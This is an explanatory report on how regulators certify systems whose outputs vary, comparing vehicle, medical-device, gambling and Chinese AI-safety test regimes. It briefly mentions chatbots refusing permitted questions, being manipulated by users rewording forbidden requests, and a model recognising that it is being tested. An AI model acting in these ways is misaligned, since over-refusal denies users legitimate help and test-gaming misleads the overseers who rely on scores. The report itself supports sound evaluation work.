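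Auditors examine the maker's safety management for problems that tests of the current version cannot reveal, such as a habit of releasing updates without checking them. After approval, the car records safety data, and the maker must report critical events promptly and submit performance figures every year. These records and reports should reveal failures too rare to appear in trials, as well as the effects of changes on the roads. The rules also assume that the software does not learn while driving, so the approved version stays fixed until the maker updates it.

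The forum issued these requirements under two treaties. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. Twelve parties, among them the United States, China and the EU, voted for it and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation binds carmakers only in countries that have written it into their own law.

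UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and members recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Nobody yet knows from experience whether the audits and monitoring catch what they should.

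American carmakers supported the adoption of the global text but doubted that much of it could become a federal standard. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), their trade association, argued that nobody has defined a "competent and careful" driver in measurable terms. It also objected to a clause under which the system "shall not cause collisions", because even a faultless driver cannot always stop in time. It wanted federal safety standards to cover only the vehicle's performance, leaving the maker's internal processes to other kinds of regulation, if anything. The industry has an obvious interest in lighter duties, and if regulators accepted every objection, they would have little left but the kind of fixed test that a system can learn to pass. But the complaint about the "competent and careful" standard seems right, and the UN's experts are still working on it. According to GlobalAutoRegs,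 they put "competent and careful driver assessments" on the agenda for a meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, along with "end-to-end systems", in which one network handles everything from camera image to steering.

### How much carries over to open-ended systems

Of the practices used to certify aircraft and vehicles, freezing the version is the easiest to apply to AI systems. A chatbot's maker could freeze the model, its hidden instructions and its filters, and tell the certifier before changing any of them. This would slow the maker down somewhat, but there is no technical obstacle.

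The operational domain is much harder to transfer. Five measurements can describe much of a landing approach because a camera can see only a limited range of things on the way to a runway. Roads are less orderly. When one expert proposed in May 2026 that the UN rules should count animals as road users, others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. Questions to a health chatbot have no natural set of measurements, so an assessor cannot divide them into 100,000 combinations and check that she has covered each one.

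A car can also detect many of the limits of its domain, such as heavy rain or the end of a motorway, and pull over. The chatbot can easily decline to answer and send the user to a pharmacist, but it first has to recognise that a question is beyond its ability. That takes the same kind of judgement that the assessor is trying to test.

Conventional monitors work for the parts of the job that a simple rule can describe. An ordinary program could look for the names of two drugs in the user's question, check them against a table of interactions and add the kidney warning regardless of what the model wrote. This check would be repeatable for "lisinopril" and "ibuprofen", and engineers could trace every line of the program, but it would not add the warning for someone who writes "my blood pressure pill" instead of the drug's name.

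Under EASA's policy on software tools, an aviation company may not need to have a tool qualified if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If the company relies on the output unchecked, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A language model could draft maintenance instructions under this policy, provided that an engineer checks every line. The 737 MAX is also a reason to test whether the engineer does, and EASA itself warns that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The policy cannot help the chatbot's user, who asked because she could not judge the answer herself.

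The UN rules depend heavily on monitoring vehicles in service, and this kind of monitoring is also weaker for chatbots. A missing kidney warning is harder to notice than a collision, because the conversation looks like any other, while a collision damages the car and American rules already require companies to report many such crashes. An automated car's record in ordinary traffic is a fair guide to its safety because other drivers seldom try to make it crash. Some people do try to make chatbots misbehave, so a chatbot's record with ordinary users is a poorer guide.

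## Medical devices: from fixed algorithms to competency tests

In the United States, software that reads scans or calculates drug doses can count as a medical device, which the FDA usually has to review before sale. For years the agency could assume, as aviation authorities do, that the version it reviewed would keep behaving as it had in testing. It has loosened this assumption in stages, and in August 2026 it asked the public what should replace it.

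### Locked algorithms and planned changes

In a 2019 proposal on software that learns from data, the FDA called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A locked program that looks for bleeding on brain scans will always mark the same scan the same way, even when it is wrong. A test on 1,000 stored scans therefore shows exactly what the program will do with those scans in a hospital.

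A locked program also cannot improve. The FDA's rules assume that a device stays much the same after review, and a significant change generally requires a new submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The 2019 proposal therefore introduced the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the maker describes in advance the changes it intends to make and how it will check each one. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress authorised them in 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025.

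The maker of the brain-scan program might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner, and to release the new version only if it still finds 95% of the bleeds in a reserved set of scans. The approval then covers both the program and a rule for changing it. This works when the maker can foresee the change and measure its effect. It works less well for a product built on another company's language model, which that company may update at any time.

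Generative AI also undermines the first half of the 2019 definition. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) described earlier AI models as "generally considered reproducible", even when nobody could fully explain them. It noted that generative products may be meant to give different outputs for the same input.

### UpDoc and the count of generative devices

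By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that any used generative AI. In September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the total had passed 1,500 and that none was generative. Some generative products have "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not allow them to be sold.

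Yet in June the company UpDoc announced the first FDA clearance for medical software with "patient-facing large language models". Its app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. McGuireWoods, a law firm, links the announcement to a clearance letter of 23 December 2025.

The two accounts probably differ because they define a generative device differently. The FDA's 2024 definition covers devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". UpDoc's main output is an insulin instruction, which ordinary code calculates. Neither the clearance letter nor the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a language model. If the FDA regards the conversation as a way of entering data, like a keyboard, it can count UpDoc as an AI device or as plain software, but not as a generative device. If the definition included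 any device with a language model, the number would be at least one.

The design keeps the variable part from setting the dose. A doctor enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by typing or talking. A separate program applies the doctor's rule and returns the new dose, by default changing it by no more than 20% at a time. According to the summary attached to the letter (FDA, 2025), if the patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

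This makes UpDoc's most dangerous calculation repeatable. Engineers can test the dosing program like any other software, and the change plan requires them to. Every automated test must pass after every change, the dosing logic must remain "deterministic", and no unit conversion may be wrong. No maker could honestly promise any of this for free conversation. The FDA required no clinical trial, because it judged UpDoc substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator whose users enter their readings on a keypad.

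The language model could still pass on the wrong facts, as Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out. Suppose a patient with a target of 80 to 130 says "one-eighteen" and the model records 180. The dosing program's calculation is perfectly repeatable, but it will treat a good reading as a high one. A single error may not matter much, because the app can average several readings. But if a patient's accent causes the same error regularly, three increases of 20% would take a dose of 30 units to about 52, unless the doctor's maximum or a report of low blood sugar stopped it.

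The public documents also do not name the language model or its version. Replacing the model is not among the changes the plan lists, so UpDoc would first have to assess itself whether a replacement needed a new submission. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* predicts that later companies will let the model make a little more of the decision with each new product. The clearance route makes that plausible, because a maker has to show only that its device is equivalent to one already on the market, and UpDoc's is now on the market.

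### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, covers devices in which the model does more than record readings. It is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses.

The paper starts from the premise that testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs may not be practical when the range of both is so large (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). But a large range doesn't by itself require a large sample. Under the 3/p rule, the number of test questions depends on the failure rate the maker has to show, not on how many questions are possible. The harder problems are knowing what mix of questions patients will ask and deciding which answers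 count as failures.

The FDA would first place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, from giving information, to telling the user what to do, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though both only provide information. Prescribing antibiotics without supervision for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

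The health chatbot would probably rank fairly high, since it tells the user whether to take ibuprofen and she cannot easily check the answer. The FDA would not consider it any less directive if it added "talk to your doctor." But the paper does not settle which chatbots are medical devices, as Covington notes, and general-purpose ones currently fall outside the FDA's oversight. The same answer about ibuprofen could therefore get a full review in a medical app and none in a general assistant. Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that it wants more oversight of chatbots regardless of how companies market them.

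### Ten things to test

A device's position on the grid would determine how much evidence its maker needs. The first kind of evidence is *benchmarking*, which means running large numbers of test cases outside the clinic. The maker would test the finished product, including its instructions and filters, not just the underlying model. The paper lists ten elements, and the maker would choose among them based on the product's use and risk.

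| Group | Element | What the tests might examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon the device sends someone for help, and whether it sends too many |
| Safety | Staying within its role | Manipulation, drift in long conversations, needless refusals |
| Safety | Admitting uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions |
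| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, conclusions reached too early |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Plain language, empathy, pressure on the patient |
| Generality | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs, long conversations |
| Generality | Performance across groups | Accents, dialects, levels of literacy |
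| Agents only | Multi-step tasks | Noticing errors in tools, asking a person before irreversible steps |

In 2019, the FDA defined a locked algorithm by its repeatability. Repeatability is now part of one of ten elements, and the FDA would measure it rather than assume it. The agency would also test how a system responds to reworded inputs, which is sensible because a system can pass either test and fail the other.

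The paper gives no pass mark for any of this. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that device makers normally derive their pass marks from a specification of what the product should do, and that the FDA does not explain how to write such a specification for a product whose outputs vary. For the chatbot, somebody would have to decide whether a warning that appears in 99 runs out of 100 meets the specification. Lenz argues that this question should come before any discussion of how to test.

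The FDA also recognises that public tests can leak into training data, become too easy or fail to represent real patients. It asks whether independent bodies could maintain secret test sets, much as Hassabis proposes for frontier models.

### From stored records to clinical trials

The paper adds a second kind of evidence, *clinical confirmation*, because a device may behave differently with real patients. It describes five approaches, each more demanding than the last.

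The mildest approach is to run the device on stored patient records. The next is "shadow deployment", in which the device works alongside a clinic and records its answers, but nobody acts on them. This avoids harm to patients, but it works better for a program that reads scans than for one that holds conversations. If a chatbot in shadow mode asks whether the user has kidney disease, the user never sees the question and can't reply. The third approach uses trained actors to play patients. They can reply, and they could also test whether the chatbot notices something that a patient mentions only in passing.

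In the fourth approach, clinicians judge how the device handles real cases, sometimes without knowing whether an answer came from a person or a machine. The last is a study that follows patients from the start, which may be a randomised trial. Only such a study can show whether patients who use the device end up healthier, but it is slow and expensive. By the 3/p rule, even a trial in which 1,000 patients come to no harm cannot rule out a harm rate of 0.3%. The FDA accepts that not every device would need such a study.

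### How good is good enough

Many medical questions have no single right answer. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". This gives the regulator a pass mark that people can understand and that allows for doctors making mistakes too.

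Comparing a device with clinicians takes many cases. Suppose that clinicians make a serious mistake in 10% of cases and that the regulator wants 95% confidence that the device does so in no more than 12%. If the device is as good as the clinicians, the assessor needs about 2,800 cases each for the device and the clinicians to have an 80% chance of showing this. The choice of clinician also matters, since a generalist sets a lower bar than a specialist for a rare disease.

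For some devices, the fair comparison is with the care that patients would otherwise receive, which may be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the FDA also asks about this comparison. A chatbot that is worse than a pharmacist could still help someone who would have taken ibuprofen without asking anybody, but it would do harm if people used it in place of the pharmacist. Where a doctor checks the device's output, it may be better to test the doctor and the device together.

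Marking thousands of answers would take clinicians a long time, so the FDA is considering letting a language model do some of it. Like a human expert, the grading model would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the device's underlying model. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, has been asking for AI grading since 2024. It suggests that experts mark 1,000 reports by hand to train an AI grader for the rest, and has proposed auditing graders against an acceptance rate above 95%.

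A grader that is right 95% of the time can help clinicians find dangerous answers, but its raw count can greatly overstate how often a device fails. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 answers are dangerous and the grader makes mistakes equally often on good and bad answers. It will flag about 500 good answers, so a device with a failure rate of 0.1% would appear to fail 5% of the time. But clinicians could read only the 510 or so flagged answers, about a twentieth of the total, and find nearly all the dangerous ones. This would fail if the grader consistently missed one kind of mistake, which is more likely when the grader and the device were trained on similar text. Clinicians would also need to read a random sample of the answers that the grader passed.

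The last proposal concerns device makers who build on someone else's model and cannot see inside it. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file, which device makers could cite with permission. The file might describe the training data, known medical failures and safeguards, and include a commitment to announce updates. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to a capsule manufacturer telling the FDA how it makes its capsules without telling the drug company. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe.

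The commitment to announce updates is probably the most valuable part, because device makers can't retest after a change they don't know about. But the FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose. A general-purpose developer for whom medical devices are a small market might never file. Device makers could insist on a fixed version in their contracts, or rerun test questions every night to detect unannounced changes, as Innolitics suggested to the FDA in 2024.

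### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after release. The paper describes three forms of monitoring. The maker could repeat the original tests on a schedule and after any change to the model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. Software could check for drift, such as a change in the kinds of patients using the device.

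Innolitics argues most forcefully for exchanging studies before release for monitoring afterward, and would profit from the change. Each study examines one version with one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it has any income. Monitoring continues for as long as people use the product and finds failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics concludes that the FDA would get more evidence for less money.

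That argument is persuasive for failures that appear only in real use, but much less so for failures that a test could have found. Suppose a device gives 100,000 answers a day and one in 200, or 500 a day, is dangerous. If clinicians review 100 random answers a week, they will take two weeks on average to see the first dangerous one, and by then patients will have received about 7,000. A test of 3,000 realistic questions before release would have found about 15 without exposing any patients. More testing beforehand would also take less work in this example, since the clinicians would review 3,000 answers in their first 30 weeks of monitoring.

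The exchange also depends on the monitoring taking place. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring but told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies' self-reporting. Lenz thinks the agency may need new legal powers for this part of the plan. If it relaxed its demands before it had those powers, patients would face the extra uncertainty without the promised protection. Congress has already told the FDA to report on whether it needs more authority over AI devices in use.

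Lenz adds that earlier FDA guidance also allowed evidence gathered after sale to make up for some uncertainty before sale, but that in practice the agency has been reluctant to accept such evidence. This may be changing, as a pilot called TEMPO exempts some digital health products from authorisation before sale while their makers collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

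Comments on the discussion paper closed on 19 October 2026. Innolitics had promised to file a comment, and advised companies that had time to answer only one of the paper's 26 questions to answer the one about this exchange. Covington warned that formal policy could be months or years away. The main guidance came several years after the 2019 proposal, and in the meantime companies had to infer the FDA's policy from individual decisions.

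### Licensing a model like a doctor

The paper's overall approach is based on how doctors qualify. Medical schools cannot test a student on every patient she will meet, so they examine her on a sample, supervise her early practice and keep checking afterwards. The FDA suggests treating a model in much the same way.

An exam is informative about a person partly because examiners can make assumptions about anyone who sits it. A student who correctly explains how three drugs interact can almost certainly count the tablets in a photograph. Models can answer difficult questions yet fail ones that most people find easy, as Humanity's First Exam showed. Examiners also know that the student has spent years with patients and teachers. ChatGPT passed the American medical licensing exam in 2023, but few people took this as proof that it could practise medicine. The exam tested its knowledge, but not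 much of the ability and experience that examiners assume a human candidate has.

Doctors also make different mistakes from one another. Suppose that each of 1,000 doctors fails to recognise a different one of 1,000 rare diseases. A patient with any of those diseases has a 99.9% chance of seeing a doctor who recognises it, and if hers does not, a second opinion will almost certainly correct the mistake. A single model that fails to recognise one of the 1,000 diseases has the same average score. But if every clinic uses that model, everybody with that disease goes undiagnosed, and asking the model again does not help. Comparing the model with a median clinician would not reveal this difference. A regulator could account for it by requiring a lower failure rate from more widely used models, or by limiting the failure rate for each disease.

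A model's maker can also replace it overnight after it passes a competency test, whereas a doctor who passes remains the same person. A careless doctor can lose her licence or savings, but any penalty for a model's errors can fall only on its maker.

In other respects a model is easier to examine than a doctor. It can answer 100,000 questions, and an assessor can repeat the whole exam after every update. The assessor can also change only the patient's accent or age in a case to see whether the advice changes. The FDA would waste these advantages if it settled for an exam as short as a doctor's. Supervised practice carries over better from doctors to models, because it involves real patients and lasts long enough to reveal faults that no examiner thought to test for.

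### Learner plates in Britain

Supervised practice is the main idea in recommendations from an independent British commission, published on 10 September 2026. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in Britain, set up the commission a year earlier. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules were sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026).

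The commission wants the MHRA to authorise new AI models in stages (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). It compares the first stage to the L-plates that learner drivers in Britain must display. A new model would work under close supervision and tight restrictions until it had proved safe in real use, and would then receive fuller authorisation. Devices would be monitored continuously for as long as they were in use. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who led the commission's technology group, said that regulators cannot rely on approving generative AI once, because it can behave differently in different circumstances and can change after release.

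Releasing a device in stages improves on the exchange the FDA is considering because it limits how many people are exposed while the uncertainty is greatest. In the earlier example, a device restricted to 1,000 answers a day would have given about 70 dangerous ones in the first two weeks instead of 7,000, and supervisors might have caught some of those before they reached a patient. The regulator would still need a rule for when to end supervision, and could use the 3/p rule to set how many supervised cases a model must handle without a failure.

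A model giving clinical advice is harder to supervise than a learner driver, whose instructor can usually see a mistake coming and has a brake pedal. The clinician has to read the model's advice closely enough to notice what is missing, and may stop doing so after a few hundred good answers. The MHRA could test whether clinicians are still reading closely by occasionally inserting a wrong answer, with safeguards to stop it from reaching the patient.

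The commission also recommends stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA and a public database of device safety records, including adverse incidents, although [such records also have gaps]. According to HTN, the commission found that many makers classify their own AI products as low-risk, which leaves regulators knowing little about how those products affect patients, and it suggested that some need more oversight than self-registration. None of this is law yet, and the government has not responded. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service has the staff, skills and systems to monitor AI on the scale now needed.

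## Certificates based on test scores: question banks, audits and gambling machines

Supervising a model in clinics takes a lot of expert time. A test with a pass mark takes less, and it can allow for outputs that vary. Gambling regulators have long certified machines whose next outcome nobody can predict, and their rules show what this kind of certificate needs.

### How Nevada certifies a slot machine

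Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14, Manufacturers, Distributors, etc* (2026), a gambling machine must pay back at least 75% of the money wagered, and the percentage must be "mathematically demonstrable". Suppose a machine has three reels with 20 positions each, which gives 8,000 equally likely combinations. On a one-credit bet, one combination pays 2,000 credits, 100 combinations pay 20 and 1,500 pay two. If every combination came up once, players would bet 8,000 credits and win back 7,000, so the payout is 87.5%. An assessor can work this out from the design without playing the machine.

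Measuring the payout by playing would be far slower, because so much of it comes from one rare jackpot. After 10,000 plays, the measured payout would typically be off by about 22 percentage points. Reducing that error to one point would take about five million plays.

The calculation holds only if the machine picks positions at random. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) therefore require a chi-squared test, which compares how often each outcome occurs with how often it should. In 10,000 spins, each of the 20 positions on a reel should come up about 500 times. The assessor squares each position's difference from 500, divides the square by 500 and adds up the results. A total above about 30 is a failure, which a fair generator will produce by chance 5% of the time. Machines with hardware generators must repeat the test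 while in use, and they lock only after two failures in a row.

A generator that repeatedly counted from 1 to 20 would get a perfect score, although any player could predict it. *Software Random Number Generator*, from Ontario's gambling regulator (AGCO), rules out such generators by also requiring numbers to be independent and unpredictable and adding tests for patterns in their order.

Nevada also stops the odds from changing after approval. A machine may not adjust itself based on how much money it has kept, and each time it starts, it must check that its software is an exact copy of the approved version. *Hacking Lottery Machines* (Schneier, 2016) describes a case in which someone had apparently altered a lottery's random number generator after a security audit, making its output predictable on three days of the year.

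Rules this precise allow private laboratories to do the testing. For example, manufacturers submit machines to GLI, which tests them against each jurisdiction's requirements (GLI, 2026).

Randomness causes little trouble in certifying gambling machines because the designer has specified how often each outcome should occur. A chatbot's maker has no such specification. The model calculates a probability for each next token, but nobody can add these up over every way of asking about ibuprofen to learn how often the kidney warning will be missing. The result also depends on what the user types, whereas a slot machine's player only places a stake and presses a button.

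Gambling machines that involve skill are a closer comparison, since their payout depends partly on the player. Nevada requires these machines to compare their actual payout with the theoretical one every 10,000 games. If the two differ by more than four percentage points three times in a row, the machine locks.

### China's question banks

China certifies a score without knowing the distribution behind it. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document on generative AI services. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect in November 2025. The standard is aimed mainly at services that can influence public opinion, and it supports their official registration. It lists 31 types of risk, including inciting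 people to overthrow the socialist system, gender discrimination, copyright infringement and endangering someone's health.

The standard describes three banks of test questions:

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 marked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers acceptable in both |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
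| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third bank prevents a model that refuses everything from passing. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system and history, gender and health, where a cautious developer might otherwise block all discussion.

The company offering the service may write and grade its own test. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, AGORA's English copy of the 2024 document, applies to providers that carry out safety assessments. Under the 2025 standard, providers should likewise repeat their in-house assessments after important updates. Whoever builds the main question bank also writes the rules for identifying bad answers. Regulators and outside evaluators can use the same methods, but the standard is only a reference for them. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it,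 along with universities and government bodies.

The standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, which contaminates the test if they reuse the same questions. The standard requires replacing questions at least once a month, but this reduces the problem only if the new ones are really different.

### What a 90% pass mark can detect

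Suppose a model must give acceptable answers to at least 900 of 1,000 questions sampled from a very large bank to pass. A model that gives acceptable answers to 88% of the bank will average 880, and chance typically moves the count by √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about ten. The pass mark is almost twice that distance above its average, so it passes about 3% of the time. A model with a rate of 92% passes 99% of the time, and one at exactly 90% passes slightly more than half the time.

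If the bank contains only the minimum of 2,000 questions, the sample covers half of it, so luck matters even less and the 88% model passes about 0.4% of the time. The refusal tests are less precise because their samples are smaller. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse, instead of the required 95%, passes about one time in ten.

The test therefore measures performance on the bank quite well, but its results are harder to apply to ordinary use. A 90% pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in the sample, but the failure rate in ordinary conversations should be lower because the bank concentrates on risky subjects. If one in 1,000 questions from the public is as risky as those in the bank, and the model fails on 10% of these, it fails once in 10,000 questions overall. At ten million questions a day, that is 1,000 unacceptable answers a day. Users might see fewer, because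 the standard measures the model's raw output and a provider can add filters.

All failures count equally in the score, so an answer that promotes terrorism lowers it no more than one that insults people from a particular region. The bank must have at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks, which concern "socialist core values" and discrimination, but only 20 on each of the other 14. In a bank of 2,000, 20 questions make up 1%, so a model that endangered the user's health in every answer on that subject could score 99%. A model that failed every question on nine of the 14 risks could still score 91%.

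A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but 20 questions are too few to support one. Even if a system answers all 20 without a failure, the result rules out only failure rates above 14%.

The score also does not cover a user who keeps rewording a forbidden request. The standard deals with such users separately, by requiring providers to monitor inputs for attacks and to warn users that anyone who repeatedly enters illegal content will be suspended from the service.

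### An Austrian audit catalogue

A score is easier to interpret if the test questions resemble those the system will get in use. The inspection company TÜV Austria bases its AI certificate on this idea. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's audit catalogue. The catalogue first appeared in 2021, and auditors have used it on several AI systems already in operation.

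The developer first defines the operational domain by specifying three things: what the system is for and where it will work, what technical conditions its inputs must meet, and how to draw a random sample of those inputs. The third is the most unusual, and Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate it with a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. If the auditor draws parts at random, a system that gets every blue part right and every red part wrong scores 80%. If she draws equal numbers of each colour, it scores 50%. Both methods are valid, but a buyer needs to know which one she used to interpret the score.

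The developer then sets minimum performance requirements based on the system's purpose, the law and an analysis of the possible effects of errors. This fits each product better than a single national pass mark, but it lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Levy and Perl want a public authority to make that decision.

The auditor then tests the system on fresh samples, and a score equal to the minimum is not enough. If the requirement is 90%, getting 94 out of 100 right does not pass, because a system at exactly 90% would do at least that well 12% of the time. Getting 188 out of 200 right, also 94%, does pass, because a system at exactly 90% would do at least that well only 3% of the time.

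Applying the Austrian rule to the Chinese test would raise the pass mark from 900 to about 916 out of 1,000. A model with a true score of exactly 90% would then pass 5% of the time instead of about half. But a good model, with a true score of 92%, would pass only about 70% of the time unless the sample were larger. The rule puts the burden on the developer to prove that the system is good enough, as Hinton wants.

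### What the auditors learned

Many of the mistakes that TÜV Austria's auditors found would have made scores meaningless. Some developers had put images from one video into both the training data and the test data. Others had tested a system only on data from German-speaking countries when they meant to sell it across Europe. Some had imitated difficult conditions with image filters instead of collecting real examples. Test sets were sometimes too small to support a confident conclusion. Some developers had seen signs of systematic faults in unusual cases but ignored them because the overall score looked good.

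Researchers made the first of these mistakes with a program for detecting pneumonia. They divided 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at random between training and checking. Many patients had images in both groups, so the program could do well by recognising the patient rather than the disease. When the researchers corrected this, its score fell. An assessor who saw only the original score could not have noticed the mistake, so the catalogue also covers how developers collect data and build the model. Schweighofer and colleagues call it an illusion that performance tests alone are enough.

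A test result no longer applies once the system is retrained, and testing each new version raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. As in the earlier example of 20 candidates, Schweighofer and colleagues divide the permitted error among the versions, but when a version passes, its share is added to the next version's. A maker that plans five versions might allot 1% to each. It tests the first at 1% and, if that version passes, tests the second at 2%. If the second fails, it tests the third at 1%.

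This works for a product with a few planned updates. A chatbot maker that releases a version every week would start with a share of about 0.1%. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000, its first version would need about 6,900 answers without a failure instead of 2,995.

The catalogue requires monitoring between tests. Where nobody can check answers quickly, Schweighofer and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the inputs. They cite a theorem showing that if the mix of inputs shifts by a distance d, the average error cannot change by more than d. In the earlier example, questions about three drugs grew from 1% to 5% of the total, so d was four percentage points, but the failure rate rose by less than a tenth of a point. This bound is too loose to show that a certificate for a failure rate of one in 1,000 still holds, but an assessor can still use a shift in the inputs to decide when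 to test again.

The Austrian approach suits systems with one narrow task. For the health chatbot, an assessor could draw questions at random from a month of real conversations. A general-purpose model has no stated use to sample from, and Schweighofer and colleagues leave such models to future work. Their certificate is not part of an accredited scheme and does not replace the assessment that the EU's AI Act requires.

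### Scores and behaviour after release

Neither the Chinese standard nor the Austrian catalogue provides evidence that a passing score leads to better behaviour in use. The Austrian audits found faults, but they don't show that certified systems later fail less often. The research centre CSET doubts, in its *Translation Snapshot* (2025), how far companies in China will follow the rules while they rush to release new models. Even if a company follows them, its model might recognise the test. To learn whether the scores matter, a regulator could compare random conversations from services that scored just above and just below 90%, or from the same service before and after its assessment.

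Gambling regulators already require a comparison of this kind. In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* requires online operators to compare each game's actual payout with the advertised one. They may, for example, calculate the payout every day from the last 30 days of play, with a tolerance that depends on how much the game's results normally vary. Operators must not combine figures so broadly that they miss a fault, such as one that affects only the mobile version. They must also investigate complaints, and may not simply tell a player that the game passed its tests, because "errors can evade testing". An approved laboratory must review the monitoring every year.

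An operator can automate this because its computers record every stake and every win. A chatbot's logs record every answer but not whether it was acceptable, so somebody has to mark a sample. Providers in China already need people to mark 1,000 test answers. If users gave permission, the same people could mark 1,000 real conversations with roughly the same effort, which would show how often users get unacceptable answers.

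## Certificates for processes: what audits and field studies show

A company that grades 1,000 real conversations learns how often its chatbot gives bad answers. Someone then has to find the cause, fix it and check the fix. Process certification covers this kind of work, and an auditor may issue a certificate without reading any of the chatbot's answers.

### The case for regulating management

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the best-known defence of this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They sort rules by the stage at which a government steps in. It can prescribe a method, such as a particular filter on every factory chimney, which works if the factories are similar enough for one filter to suit them all. It can instead limit the result, such as the soot that leaves the chimney, and let each factory decide how to comply, which works if inspectors can measure soot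 cheaply. Where companies differ widely and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer argue for regulating the planning stage, by requiring each company to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and keep records.

American meat plants work under rules of this kind. A sausage maker has to list hazards such as bacteria, choose the steps at which it can control them, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and log the temperature of each batch. An inspector can read the log even though she cannot test every sausage. A poultry plant would write a very different plan under the same rules.

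AI developers seem to fit this description well. Software that ranks job applicants and a chatbot that answers medical questions can fail in different ways, and their makers know far more about them than any official does. Measuring a low failure rate also takes thousands of expert judgements.

Coglianese and Lazer recognised that a company that knows more than its regulator can also write a plan that looks thorough but changes little. Management rules are most attractive where results are hard to measure, which is also where officials will find it hardest to tell whether the management is any good. Scientists know how long bacteria survive at a given temperature, so a meat plant's temperature log is good evidence of whether its sausage is safe, but nobody knows how many missing kidney warnings a chatbot's maker prevents by holding a monthly risk meeting.

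### Who assesses whom under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessment only for "high-risk" systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for these. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes such as hiring, education or identifying people by their faces. Others are safety components of products, such as machines and medical devices, that already need an outside assessment under another EU law.

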